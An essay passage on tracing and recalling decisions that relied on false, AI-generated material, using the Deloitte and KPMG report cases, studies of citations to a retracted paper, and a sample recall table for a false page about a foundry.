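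Deloitte's 2025 report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations shows why a recall has to cover individual claims. The department paid about A$440,000 for a review of the system it used to penalise jobseekers who missed their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, and Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed. That may be reasonable if they rested on other evidence, but a reader can check this only if someone has recorded which sources each recommendation relied on.

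KPMG faced a harder problem in 2026 because it had already published its report. The October 2025 report on AI in business made false claims about the use of AI at the bank UBS, Swiss Federal Railways, Transport for London and NHS Greater Manchester, according to International Accounting Bulletin. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, flagged the errors, and the Financial Times verified them. GPTZero found only 5 of the 45 citations accurate, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026).

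KPMG removed the report about eight months after publishing it. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* quotes a spokesperson as saying that KPMG expects its people to validate AI content and verify sources. But removing a web page doesn't correct a case study that a manager has already copied into a proposal. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, uses the term "secondary hallucinations" for false claims that people and AI systems repeat because they trust the firm that published them (quoted in The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*).

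Science has the same difficulty with retracted papers. Schneider and colleagues (2020) traced citations of a clinical trial report that a journal had retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Of the 112 later citations they could examine, 107 didn't mention the retraction. A publisher should therefore leave a notice at the old address that lists the false claims, and organisations that use outside reports should keep their own record of what they took from them.

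The record of each decision has to exist before anyone finds the error. It should name the claim, the analysis the claim came from, the software version and the person responsible. When the MiWaves developers found a bug that made their algorithm mistake the time of day, they gave the corrected software a new version number and recorded when they installed it, so they could tell which decisions the faulty version had made.

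For the false page on the foundry, the recall list might look like this:

| What relied on the page | Who is responsible | Can it still be undone? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stop on orders | Head of purchasing | Yes | Resume orders today |
| The two-year contract | Finance director | Yes, for a penalty | Reopen the decision and ask for exit terms |
| A warning to a sister company | Head of purchasing | Unknown | Phone today and ask what the company did |
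| The weekly summary, sent to 40 people | Analyst | Not completely | Send the correction to the same 40 people |

The firm should first contact people who are about to pass a commitment point. If the sister company plans to drop the foundry this afternoon, calling them is more urgent than correcting the summary. Each person should reply by a set date, and someone should follow up with those who don't.

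A firm can reopen a decision without reversing it. The finance director should ask whether the firm would sign the contract today, given what it now knows and what leaving would cost. Someone who didn't make the original choice should review the answer.

The firm also has to remove or clearly mark the false page and every copy of it in any folder its AI systems read. Otherwise, next quarter's analysis may cite the weekly summary as evidence that the foundry is going bankrupt. Staff can check by asking the system about the foundry again and looking at the sources it used.
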